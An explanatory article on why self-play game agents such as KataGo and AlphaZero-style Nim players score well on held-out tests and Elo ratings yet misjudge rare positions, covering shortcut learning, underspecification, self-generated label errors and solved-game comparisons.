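# Why game-playing AI agents pass standard tests and still misunderstand the game: the Go programs and related cases

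## Go, self-play training and how game programs are tested

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score for the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. This method has produced programs that beat the best human players of Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Some of these programs also misjudge positions that a beginner reads correctly, and the usual tests of playing strength don't reveal these errors. Most of the evidence comes from Go, and much of it from a single program, KataGo.

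### The rules of Go

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones do not move once placed. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines, not diagonally. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the opponent captures the whole group and removes it from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move.

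Here is the lower left corner of a board, with X for Black, O for White and dots for empty points:

```
3  O  O  O  O  .
2  X  X  X  X  O
1  .  .  .  X  O
   A  B  C  D  E
```

Black's five stones form one group, and White has filled all its outside liberties, leaving only A1, B1 and C1. Assuming White's own stones are safe, the group's survival depends on B1. If Black plays there, A1 and C1 become separate enclosed points, which Go players call eyes. A white stone at A1 would have no liberties and would still leave Black with C1, so it would capture nothing (many rule sets forbid the move). The same holds for C1. White can therefore never take the last liberty, and the group is alive.

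If White plays B1 first, Black can no longer make two eyes. If Black answers at A1 to attack the white stone, Black's only liberty is C1, and White plays there and captures all six black stones. The group is dead once White plays B1, although it is still on the board. Much of playing Go well is telling live groups from dead ones before any stones are captured.

Some groups live without two eyes. In a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whichever side plays there first loses its stones, so both sides leave the area alone. Other groups are so secure that the opponent could not capture them even with unlimited moves in a row, as with Black's corner after B1. Programmers call these groups pass-alive because their owner could pass for the rest of the game without losing them. The ko rule stops players from capturing and recapturing a single stone forever by forbidding an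 immediate recapture that would repeat the previous position.

A ladder is a forced chase. The attacker puts a stone in atari, leaving it one liberty. The defender extends the stone to gain a second liberty, and the attacker fills one of the two, putting the longer group in atari again. The stones zigzag diagonally across the board until they reach the edge, where the defender runs out of liberties and loses the whole group. But if one of the defender's stones is already in the path, the group connects to it and escapes. A single stone on the far side of the board can decide whether starting the chase wins or loses the game. Human players learn ladders early because following one takes more patience than judgement.

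A player with nothing left to gain may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side's score is the number of board points it occupies or surrounds. White, who moves second, also gets a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), the paper that introduced KataGo.

Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computer programs mostly play under Tromp-Taylor rules, a short formal rule set that scores the board as it stands. If both sides passed just after White took B1 in the corner above, Black would still score five points for five doomed stones, and A1 and C1 would count for neither side because they touch both colours. To avoid this, White has to play the moves that capture the group. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail KataGo's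 version of the rules, which makes one exception by first removing stones inside an opponent's pass-alive area.

### Training by self-play

For a long time, programmers struggled to write strong Go programs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Go has about 10^170 legal positions and roughly 250 moves available at each turn. It says the older chess methods failed because hand-written scoring rules could not capture notions such as influence or the safety of a group, which depend on the whole board. The breakthrough was AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned partly from 30 million positions played by human experts. Its successor AlphaGo Zero used no human games, and AlphaZero extended the same method to chess and shogi.

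*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the AlphaZero procedure, which starts with a neural network with random parameters. The network takes a board position and produces two outputs. One is a list of probabilities over the possible moves (362 in Go, one for each point plus the pass). The other is a number *v* that estimates the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. People call the part that produces the move probabilities the policy network and the part that produces *v* the value network, even when the two share most of their layers.

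The program does not simply play the move that the policy network likes best. It first looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step walks down from the current position, choosing at every branch the move *c* with the highest score. In KataGo's version, as Wu gives it, the score is

$$V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N(c)}$$

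where *V(c)* is the average value found so far below that move, *P(c)* is the policy network's probability for it, *N(c)* is how often the search has already gone that way, and *N*total is the sum of those counts over all the moves at that branch. When the walk steps off the edge of the tree, the search adds the new position, the network evaluates it, and the result feeds into the averages along the path.

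An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose the search has made 100 visits and values run from 0 to 1. Move A has a policy probability of 0.50, 80 visits and an average value of 0.60, so its score is 0.60 + 1.1 × 0.50 × 10/81, or about 0.67. Move B has a probability of 0.10, 4 visits and an average value of 0.50, but its score is higher, at 0.50 + 1.1 × 0.10 × 10/5 = 0.72. The search visits B next because B has had so few visits. A move with a policy probability of 0.001 would get a bonus of only 0.011 even before its first visit, so the search may never try it.

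Search effort is usually measured in visits, though some papers count playouts or simulations, which are equivalent here. AlphaZero used 800 per move during training. When the search stops, the program picks its move according to the visit counts, which are normally a better guide than the policy network's first proposal. For example, the search may find a strong reply three turns after a move that looked natural. The average value of the positions after that move then falls, and later visits go to other moves.

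The program plays both sides of a whole game in this way, which is what self-play means, and the finished game supplies two training targets for each recorded position. The policy target is the distribution of visits, written π, so the network learns to propose straight away what the search took hundreds of visits to find. The value target is the result of the game, *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

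$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. If the network estimated 0.8 for a game it then lost, the term is (−1 − 0.8)² = 3.24; if it had won, the term would be 0.04. The second term grows as the proposed probabilities **p** move away from the search's distribution, and the third keeps the parameters small. The adjusted network plays the next batch of games, and the loop repeats. For Go, Silver and colleagues ran the loop for 34 hours and 21 million games, using 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate the games.

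Both targets come from the program's own play. The rules supply only the result of a finished game, and no teacher marks a position as misjudged. The program therefore learns about a position only if it reaches that position, or a similar one, while playing against itself. Developers add randomness so that self-play reaches a wider range of positions. In KataGo's training, random noise makes up a quarter of the weight in the policy's proposals for the current move, and once the search tries a move suggested by the noise, it must visit that move a minimum number of times. Wu observed that without this minimum, a good move found by chance could get a poor first evaluation and not be explored further.

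### The programs

Four open programs built on this procedure appear repeatedly in the research on blind spots. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of the DeepMind method for Go, trained for about two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Leela Zero uses the same method with computing time that volunteers donate, and *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that the approach has worked for chess as well as Go. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, grew out of Leela Zero. KataGo, by David Wu, is the most efficient of the Go programs. It overtook ELF OpenGo after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs and playing 4.2 million games against itself.

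KataGo owes part of that speed to extra training targets and input features that AlphaZero lacked. Its network learns to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board as well as the winner, so misjudging a corner produces an error for that corner and not only for the result of the game. Its inputs also mark how many liberties a stone has (up to three), which stones an opponent could capture in a ladder, and which areas are pass-alive. KataGo therefore has the most built-in Go knowledge of the four programs, and a poor grasp of liberties would be a surprising weakness.

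Researchers still use this design. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes AlphaZero as its framework and KataGo as its closest practical model, and researchers also apply the same training to games that barely existed two years ago.

### How developers measure strength

The most direct check is standard in machine learning. Developers hold some self-play games out of training and compute the loss on their positions, which measures how closely the network's proposals match the search and how well its estimates predict the winners. This is an i.i.d. test, meaning its cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training data. Developers also use the loss for smaller decisions. Wu, for example, trained a larger network alongside the current one and switched to it once its average loss had caught up.

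A low loss is only indirect evidence that a network will win games, so developers also play new versions against old ones. AlphaGo Zero replaced its best network only when a challenger won 55% of the games between them. KataGo's candidates had to win at least 100 of 200 test games against the current network. AlphaZero had no such requirement and updated a single network continually.

To compare many versions and programs on one scale, developers use the Elo rating, which comes from human chess. Each player has a number *R*, and the expected score of player A against player B is

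$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. The formula also runs backwards, from results to ratings. In a match at 1,600 playouts a move, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, a score of 0.5975, and the gap that would produce such a score is 400 × log₁₀(0.5975/0.4025), or 69 points. Wu attaches a margin of 36 points either way, so even 400 games fix the difference only roughly.

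Elo ratings use one number per player to predict the result of every pairing. If A is rated 200 points above B, and B 200 above C, then A should score 0.91 per game against C, even if they have never played each other. This works well enough for most programs and most people. But no set of ratings can describe three players if A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged making the same assumption when they estimated how KataGo compares with humans. They started from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. They took this to mean a win rate of at least 90% against the best living player, though they conceded that 20 straight wins guarantee only about 83% at the usual confidence level. They then used matches between programs to estimate KataGo's rating. The strongest KataGo network of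 the time, playing its policy network's moves with no search, rated about 2,740, the level of a weak professional, on a public list whose top human had 3,845. With eight playouts a move it ranked in the world's top 500, and with more than 128 it was superhuman. At 512 its estimated rating was about 4,500, at which the formula would give the world's best human roughly two wins in a hundred games. The exact figures are somewhat doubtful because the estimate involves so many steps, but an error of a hundred points or so would not change the conclusion at the higher settings.

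Matches against people remain the test that persuades the public. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016, and won a match against the Chinese champion Ke Jie the next year (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*). In chess, where programs had long been stronger than people, AlphaZero played 100 games against the leading engine, Stockfish, and lost none.

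Current work still follows this pattern. Chen, Arjonilla and colleagues (*WallZero*, 2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program for WallGo, a territory game from a 2025 television series. They compared versions of the program in a tournament of 1,000 games per pair, then invited two Go professionals to play the final version. The program won all eight games, which supports their conclusion that it plays above the level of those two professionals.

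KataGo did as well as any Go program on measures of this kind, and by 2023 it was the strongest one the public could download. That year Wang and colleagues reported an opponent that lost to human amateurs but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

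## Why an i.i.d. test misses rare and shared errors

An i.i.d. test estimates a single average. Let *P* be a distribution over cases, each made up of an input *x* and a label *y* that counts as its right answer. Let *f* be the trained network and ℓ the loss on one case. The test estimates the expected loss

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

by taking the mean over *n* cases from *P*, independent of one another and of the training cases, which also come from *P*. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, spell out what "the same distribution" requires: the process that generates the cases and the way of sampling them must both be identical. Developers usually arrange this by splitting one pool of data at random.

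With a large *n*, the result is a good estimate of the average loss on further cases from *P*, but not of the loss on any particular case. Geirhos and colleagues write that, to score well, a network only has to be roughly right on a part of the input space that holds most of the probability.

The test does catch memorisation. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual measure, the generalisation gap, which is the test loss minus the training loss. A network that has stored its training cases without learning anything general has a large gap. But a gap of zero doesn't prove that a network has learned anything, since one that guesses at random on both sets also has a gap of zero.

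### Positions, games and levels

For game-playing agents the test takes three forms, which differ in what counts as a case.

Go developers compute held-out loss on positions from self-play, labelled with the same two targets as in training. The split has to keep whole games together, because neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share a result, so splitting a game would put near copies of training positions in the test set.

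In a match against the usual opponents, each test case is a whole game, and the loss depends only on who won. The two players, the starting position and any randomness the players use determine the distribution of games. A 60% win rate is then a sound forecast for more games between the same players from the same starting position.

In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, Tan and Motani (2022) show that such a forecast can be correct for the board tested and wrong for one that is almost the same. Their game uses a seven-by-seven board on which a brick blocks one square. The first player wins by getting four in a row, and they argue that this player can always force a win wherever the brick stands. They trained an AlphaZero-style program with the brick in the centre. Moving first, it beat a conventional search program 100–0. When they moved the brick one square diagonally, it lost 0–100, even with ten times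 as much search. These scores suggest that the hundred games were nearly repeats of each other, so their wider trial is better evidence. Over all 49 brick positions, with ten games on each, the program won 139 of 490 games, and more search raised the total to 364.

The third form applies to video games with generated levels, and each case is a level. The standard procedure for Procgen, a suite of such games, is to train an agent on 200 levels and test it on the generator's full range. Many older results lack even this check. Kirk and colleagues point out that researchers tested Atari agents in exactly the environment where the agents had trained. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) treats each level like a single example in ordinary machine learning, and proves that the best policy for a finite set of levels can differ from the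 best policy for the game. An agent may recognise a level from its background, or because it is the only one with two enemies before the first platform, and then play it from memory. Testing on new levels exposes this memorisation, but it cannot expose a rule that is wrong about the game and still works on every level the generator produces.

### How the agent's own play sets the distribution

A self-play agent produces its own test set, unlike an image classifier, which has no influence on which photographs its developers collect. If π is the agent's way of choosing moves, the held-out positions come from a distribution *d*<sub>π</sub>, which weights each position by how often π reaches it when playing both sides.

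Suppose a position arises only if one player makes six particular moves, each of which the agent would choose one time in ten, while the other player answers normally. Self-play reaches that position in one game in a million (0.1⁶). The training and test sets both come from these games, so the position is missing from both, and the test loss stays low whether or not the agent understands it. Playing more games with the same agent adds more of the positions it already tends to reach.

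In a game with an exact solver, a program can be tested outside this distribution. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Connect Four and compared its moves with the solver's best moves. The program chose one of the best moves 78.5% of the time in its own games, but 58.9% of the time in positions created by playing random legal moves. The second figure comes from only 56 positions, so it is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and random positions may simply be harder. The solver also ranks quick wins above slow ones, so some of the moves counted as mismatches may still win. Still, a drop is what one would expect if the program had learned mainly about positions it tends to reach.

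### Rare positions

Suppose a fraction *p* of the positions in *P* are ones that the agent misjudges, and a developer samples *n* positions at random. The chance that the sample contains none of them is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If the program misjudges one position in a million (*p*) and the test samples 100,000 positions at random (*n*), the chance that the test includes none of the misjudged positions is *e*<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 90%. The developer would need roughly three million positions for a 95% chance of including at least one.

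Real test sets are even less likely to catch the error because their positions come from games. A misjudged group can stay on the board for twenty moves, so misjudged positions come in clusters of about twenty. If the 100,000 positions come from complete games, the expected number of misjudged positions is still 0.1, but the expected number of clusters is only 0.005. The chance of catching at least one misjudged position falls from about 10% to 0.5%.

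Even if the test set included one such position, the average error would not reveal it. The squared error of a value estimate between −1 and +1 is at most 4, so one completely wrong position among 100,000 raises the average by no more than 0.00004. If the squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.8, an ordinary amount, chance alone moves the average by about 0.0025 from one test set to the next, about sixty times as much. To find the mistake, a developer would have to examine the individual positions with the largest errors and know which estimates were mistaken.

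In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then took correctly classified points and moved each one along its own sphere in small steps that increased the network's loss, until they found errors. The nearest error was 0.18 away on average, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. All the errors were legitimate inputs of the kind the network had trained on, but random sampling had almost no chance of hitting one.

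An opponent in a board game can do this kind of search because the opponent chooses half the moves. In the example of the six unlikely moves, a player who has learned the sequence makes all six on purpose. The agent has not changed, but a position that came up in one game per million now comes up in nearly every game.

The general statement uses a second distribution *Q* for the positions that arise against the new opponent. For any loss that is never negative,

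$$R_Q(f) \le \left(\max_s \frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}\right) R_P(f)$$

where *s* runs over positions. If the new opponent makes no position more than ten times as common as before, the average loss can grow at most tenfold, and a good test result still means something. If some positions become a million times as common, an error rate of one in a million can become an error rate of one. And if *Q* includes positions that *P* never contains, the ratio has no limit and the test result places no constraint on how the agent plays there. *P* covers whatever opponents the developer happened to use, so a long and varied list of them makes the bound tighter, though only for opponents who resemble those on the list.

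*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argued that standard ways of evaluating reinforcement-learning agents are very inefficient at finding rare catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety. It recommended searching for failures directly. Wang and colleagues did this with KataGo by training an opponent solely to beat it.

### Different rules with the same score

Rarity explains how a test can miss an error, but not why an agent misjudges a whole class of positions in the same way instead of making random mistakes. To explain that, we need to ask which rule the network has learned.

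Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures of the same kind correctly, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects appeared in other places, because it had learned their positions, not their shapes. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, position, and number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no amount of testing on similar pictures can tell them apart. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it succeeds on the training data and on an i.i.d. test but fails on data that differ systematically from both. They trace many known failures to shortcuts, including that of a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital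 an X-ray came from.

Go has a similar choice of rules. Strong players rarely lose a very large group, because they see the danger early and either rescue the group or avoid building it. In their games, "this group has forty stones, so it is alive" would agree with "this group can make two eyes" nearly every time. This example is invented, and a network need not store either rule in words. The rules give different answers when someone surrounds a large group that has no eyes, which rarely happens in the training games because the players are good at preventing it.

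*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. In a structural failure, the wrong rule scores better on the training distribution than the right one. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, so a classifier that uses the ink will score higher than one that ignores it, until they are tested on photographs without ink. In underspecification, many different rules score equally well, and incidental details of training determine which one the developer gets. A good rule may be among them, but the developer can't use the i.i.d. score to identify it.

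The simplest illustration from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and when β = 0.7 and *D* = 2, so data from the first weeks fit both pairs equally well. But in the same standard model, about 30% of the population is ill at the peak with the first pair and under 5% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues show cases in which the predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

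They found the same thing in large networks. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary test was almost no help in predicting its score on the pixelated one. The drop to 19.7% could have a structural cause, or the pictures could be hard to read. But the copies had the same data and design, so the spread between them is the evidence for underspecification.

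The spheres experiment shows such a set of equally good rules in a form simple enough to inspect. Gilmer and colleagues trained a second network whose behaviour depends on 500 numbers, all of which must lie in a known range for it to classify every point correctly. After training on a million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points, even though well over half of the numbers were out of range, because their errors cancelled out on typical points. When the researchers started the network from a perfect setting and kept training it, its average loss fell, but within 1,000 steps it no longer classified every point correctly. With 50 million training points, the same network got all 500 numbers right. More data from the same distribution can therefore sometimes identify the correct rule, but not when the cases that would distinguish the rules never occur in that distribution.

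Work from the last two years has mostly made these ideas more exact. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on a formal definition of a shortcut. Some judge a feature by how it generalises, others by how easily an attacker can disturb it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended one on every training input but takes fewer symbols to write down. If the task is to recognise strings of zeros followed by equally many ones, and the training set contains only two such strings, a list of those two may be shorter than the general rule, in which case a learner that favours short rules will choose the list.

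*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes shortcuts to statistical dependence, in the training data, between features that matter for the task and features that don't. Too little variety within each part of a dataset, or large differences between the parts, creates this dependence. In the Go example, the dependence between a group's size and its safety comes from the players' own skill, so stronger self-play could well increase it.

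*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) shows, in a simplified mathematical model, that a misleading correlation in the training data does not always take over the learned rule, and that a network can learn the shortcut without failing later. The network fails only if the correlation in the test data drops below a certain threshold, and it does worse than guessing only if the correlation reverses. The model covers only two-way classification, which is simpler than a game, but it suggests that a Go program could rely on a shortcut without harm for millions of games and then lose repeatedly to an opponent who seeks out positions where the correlation reverses.

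### Labels that repeat the mistake

So far we have assumed that the labels are right. In self-play, the labels come from the agent, so a mistake that both sides share can end up in them.

Suppose a game depends on whether the black corner group from the explanation of Go's rules survives. It is White's turn, and White can kill the group at B1, but the program wrongly treats the group as safe. Because the program plays both colours, it makes the same mistake as White and plays elsewhere instead of attacking. The group is still on the board at the end, Black wins, and the position enters the data with a result of +1 for Black.

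A network that estimates +0.9 for Black has a squared error of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. One that reads the corner correctly and estimates −0.9 has a squared error of (1 + 0.9)² = 3.61. The test penalises the correct reading 361 times as heavily as the wrong one, and training pushes the network towards the wrong one. No strong program would misread such a small corner, because a few moves of search settle it, but the same arithmetic applies to a group that takes forty moves to capture.

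The value target is really

$$v^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,z \mid s,\ \text{both sides play } \pi\,]$$

the average result from position *s* when the present agent plays both sides. The true value of the position, usually written *v*\*(*s*), is the result when both sides play perfectly. A held-out test measures how well the network predicts *v*<sup>π</sup>. It can do so flawlessly and still be wrong about *v*\* wherever the agent's own play is wrong, so this error survives even if the position is common and the test set is enormous.

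If the labels were correct, a network that read every group properly would score at least as well as one that used a shortcut, and the problem would be underspecification. When the labels contain the shared mistake, the proper reading scores worse, and the failure is structural in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. The policy targets have a related weakness, because the search that produces them relies on the same value estimates. Kong and colleagues describe how errors in the policy and value estimates distort the search targets, which then shape the next round of self-play. They connect this loop with a distinction from Zhou and Riis, who call an agent a champion if it wins from the normal starting position and an expert if it moves correctly in every legal position. Zhou and Riis doubt that self-play alone turns champions into experts in games such as Nim, where players take objects from heaps.

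A match against another program can expose the mistake, because an opponent that finds the killing move will play it. But the usual opponents are earlier versions of the same program, or programs trained by the same method, and they may well make the same mistake. If neither player ever attacks the group, playing more games will not reveal that it was dead.

### The objection from rarity

One could reply that rare errors don't matter much. If a position comes up once in a million, a program that gets it wrong is in practice as good as one that gets it right, and developers should spend their effort on positions people actually meet.

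For many uses, rare errors deserve the small weight an i.i.d. test gives them. Suppose a program makes 100 decisions per game, misjudges one position in a million, and loses the game whenever it does. It then loses one extra game in 10,000, too few to matter to someone who uses it for practice. There is also some evidence that the remaining errors of a well-trained network can be forgivable. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) reports on an image task with 66 million training examples and known correct answers. Most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary between the classes, and a search confined to realistic images was over 90% less effective than an unrestricted one. The images that remained vulnerable were harder for people too. According to the paper, this result becomes harder to achieve as the number of dimensions rises. The Go errors are different in kind,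 since amateurs read those positions without trouble.

The objection depends on three conditions. Future positions must come from roughly the distribution the developer tested. An error must do little enough harm that its rarity makes up for it. And there must be no one who has both a reason to look for the error and the means to find it.

The second condition is harder to meet as use increases. An error with a probability of one in a million is likely to be absent from a test of 100,000 cases but almost certain to occur somewhere in ten million uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small evaluation to the worst behaviour to expect in a deployment up to a thousand times larger. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains agents so that such forecasts become more accurate. These methods help when only the number of uses grows. The 2025 paper explicitly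 does not study changes in the distribution of queries, and a hostile opponent causes such a change.

In a competitive game the third condition is the weakest, because the opponent gains by finding the error and can practise against a downloaded copy as often as they like. Once one player finds a winning sequence and publishes it, others can repeat it, and the position stops being rare.

The objection also concerns how often a program will lose, not what it has learned. If a program misreads a group that any beginner can see is dead, it has not learned the beginner's rule, however rarely the position arises. To measure how far its rule departs from the correct one, researchers need positions with known answers, including positions that no sensible game would reach. Nobody can supply those for the whole of Go, but several smaller games have complete solutions.

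## Strong play and correct play in games with known solutions

It is hard to define what it means for a program to "understand" chess or Go, but in a solved game researchers can check in which legal positions a program chooses a correct move. They compare its choices with an oracle, a solver that gives the result of any position under perfect play. A correct move keeps the best result still available, so in a won position only winning moves are correct.

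Game theorists call a game weakly solved if they know a strategy that secures the best available result from the starting position, and strongly solved if they know a correct move for every position that legal play can reach. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) divide trained agents the same way. A champion gets the best available result against any opponent, while an expert plays a correct move in every reachable position. A champion may still play badly in positions it can avoid, and Zhou and Riis compare it to a fighter who is helpless in the jungle but can always force the fight onto the savanna.

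A champion is guaranteed only the result that perfect play by both sides would give from the starting position. If the first player can force a win, a champion that moves first must win, but one that moves second is guaranteed nothing better than a loss. The agent moving second still meets the definition even if its opponent blunders on the first move and it fails to take advantage.

Zhou and Riis also suspect, but don't prove, that in some games only an expert can be a champion, because the winning side can't stop the opponent from steering the game into unfamiliar positions.

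### Nim and the nim-sum

Nim is a convenient test because its whole solution fits in a few lines. Players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several shared heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same moves available in any position. Chess and Go are partisan games because each player has their own pieces.

To find out who is winning, write the size of each heap in binary and look at each column. Put a 1 under the column if it contains an odd number of ones, and a 0 if it contains an even number. The result is the nim-sum. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

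```
1        0 0 0 1
3        0 0 1 1
5        0 1 0 1
7        0 1 1 1
9        1 0 0 1
         -------
nim-sum  1 0 0 1
```

If the nim-sum is not zero, the player to move can win by making it zero. Here only the heap of 9 has a one in the leftmost column, so the winning move must reduce that heap. Every column has an even number of ones only if the heap is reduced to 0, so the player takes all nine counters.

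The opponent now faces a nim-sum of zero, and any move makes it nonzero because changing one heap changes at least one column. After each such move, the first player makes it zero again. The empty board also has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring the zero takes the last counter.

A column's parity is whether it holds an odd or even number of ones. Adding or removing a single counter can change a winning position into a losing one, or the reverse.

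### Winning without knowing the rule

Zhou and Riis illustrate the difference between a champion and an expert with a board that has one heap of 2 and many heaps of 1. With 100 heaps of 1, the ones cancel out and the nim-sum is 2, so the only winning move is to take both counters from the heap of 2. The opponent then faces 100 single counters. Neither player has a real choice from there, because each turn must remove exactly one counter, and the agent takes the last one.

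An agent that trains by self-play on this board needs to discover only one move to win every game in which it moves first. It can do this without knowing anything about odd and even numbers.

With the same heap of 2 but only 57 single heaps, an agent that takes both counters again will lose, because 57 is odd and the opponent will take the last single. The right move is to take one counter from the heap of 2, which leaves 58 singles. Zhou and Riis give the winning opening as taking one or two counters, and which of these wins depends on whether the number of singles is odd or even. An agent that opens every training game by taking both counters never meets this position, so its results stay perfect whether or not it would play the position correctly. An i.i.d. test would miss an error there for the same reason.

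An opponent can easily reach such a position. If the opponent moves first and takes a single, 99 singles remain, and the agent has to take one counter from the large heap on its first turn.

### The Nim experiments

Zhou and Riis (*Machine Learning*, 2026) trained agents on boards of five, six and seven heaps. The largest board starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 counters, and the smaller boards omit the last one or two heaps. The training followed the AlphaZero procedure but used an LSTM, a network that reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a memory as it goes. Such a network can in principle compute parity by keeping a single running digit. The policy and value networks shared a memory of 128 numbers.

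They first measured strength in the usual way, by playing each new version against all its predecessors and computing an Elo rating. The rating climbed quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six, and with seven it levelled off after about 420 rounds of training. They then compared the networks' outputs with the nim-sum, using all positions of the five-heap game and 10,000 random positions from each larger game. The share of won positions in the table follows from the nim-sum rule.

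| Heaps | Legal positions | Visits per move | Positions won for the player to move | Value network correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90.0% | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | 92.5% | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | 93.6% | about 50% |

Zhou and Riis read the last column as a fall from good judgement to random guessing. But the five-heap figure may not show good judgement. Only 384 of the 3,840 positions have a nim-sum of zero, so a network that called every position a win would also score 90%. With seven heaps, the same rule would score almost 94%, much better than the network's 50%, provided that the random sample had the usual mix of wins and losses.

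Self-play may explain why the larger networks didn't learn even the lazy rule. Every finished game has a loser, so about half of the training labels are losses, but lost positions are rare among all legal positions. A network that can't distinguish won positions from lost ones produces estimates near zero, and their sign is more or less arbitrary.

The policy network is a clearer test, because no crude rule picks out the winning move. With five heaps, the move it rated highest was correct far more often than a random one, but in only about 40% of positions, judging by Zhou and Riis's comparison with another version of the agent (described below). With seven heaps, it was barely better than random choice. The training losses fell in all three games, so the networks were fitting their targets better without learning how to play most positions.

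From the five-heap start, the policy network assigned 97.9% probability to the winning move, taking all nine counters from the last heap. Zhou and Riis then tried heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, where the only winning move is to take seven from the last heap. The policy network assigned 97.4% to taking eight. The value network rated the position after that move as almost certainly lost, so the two halves of the same network contradicted each other. Even so, the search failed to find the winning move in over four million visits. By the reported percentages, it tried the winning move once in the first 65,536 visits and about nine times in total.

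That position arises after one move, if the opponent goes first and takes two counters from the heap of 7, which is a mistake. By the end of training the agent nearly always opened by removing the heap of 9, so it had little practice in answering any other opening.

More search corrected the error in a six-heap position, where the winning move's share of visits rose from 0.29% after 1,024 visits to 99.1% after four million. At the seven-heap start, however, the policy network spread its probability almost evenly over the 49 moves and the value network rated every outcome near zero, so the search had little guidance. Two of the three winning moves received 1.15% and 0.65% of four million visits, less than an even split would have given them.

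### How much of this is due to parity

Zhou and Riis blame parity, and theory supports their explanation. If twenty lights are each on or off at random, someone who sees nineteen of them is no better at guessing whether an odd number are on than someone who sees none. A neural network normally improves by finding features that predict the answer slightly better than chance and combining them, but this task has no such features. In Go or chess, by contrast, a player who sees most of the board can usually make a good guess about who is ahead.

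Incorrect labels make parity even harder to learn. In earlier work, Zhou and Riis found that a modest share of them was enough to make a network guess parity at random on strings of moderate length. Self-play produces many incorrect labels early on, when both sides play badly.

To check their explanation, Zhou and Riis ran two controls on the five-heap board. In one, they replaced the network with lookup tables, which store a separate entry for each position and do not generalise. With the same training procedure, the tables reached about 80% accuracy and gave the right move about twice as often as the network did. So self-play and search were producing usable targets, and much of the network's trouble was in generalising from them. A table works here because training can visit most of the 3,840 positions, but it would be useless in Go, which has far too many.

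In the other control, each player could take counters only from certain heaps, so the best strategy was to take one counter at a time and make one's own supply last. The network learned this within ten rounds. This is weaker evidence about parity, because "always take one" is about as simple as a strategy can be, and a network that mastered it might still fail at many games that have nothing to do with parity. The result does show that the program and its board encoding were sound.

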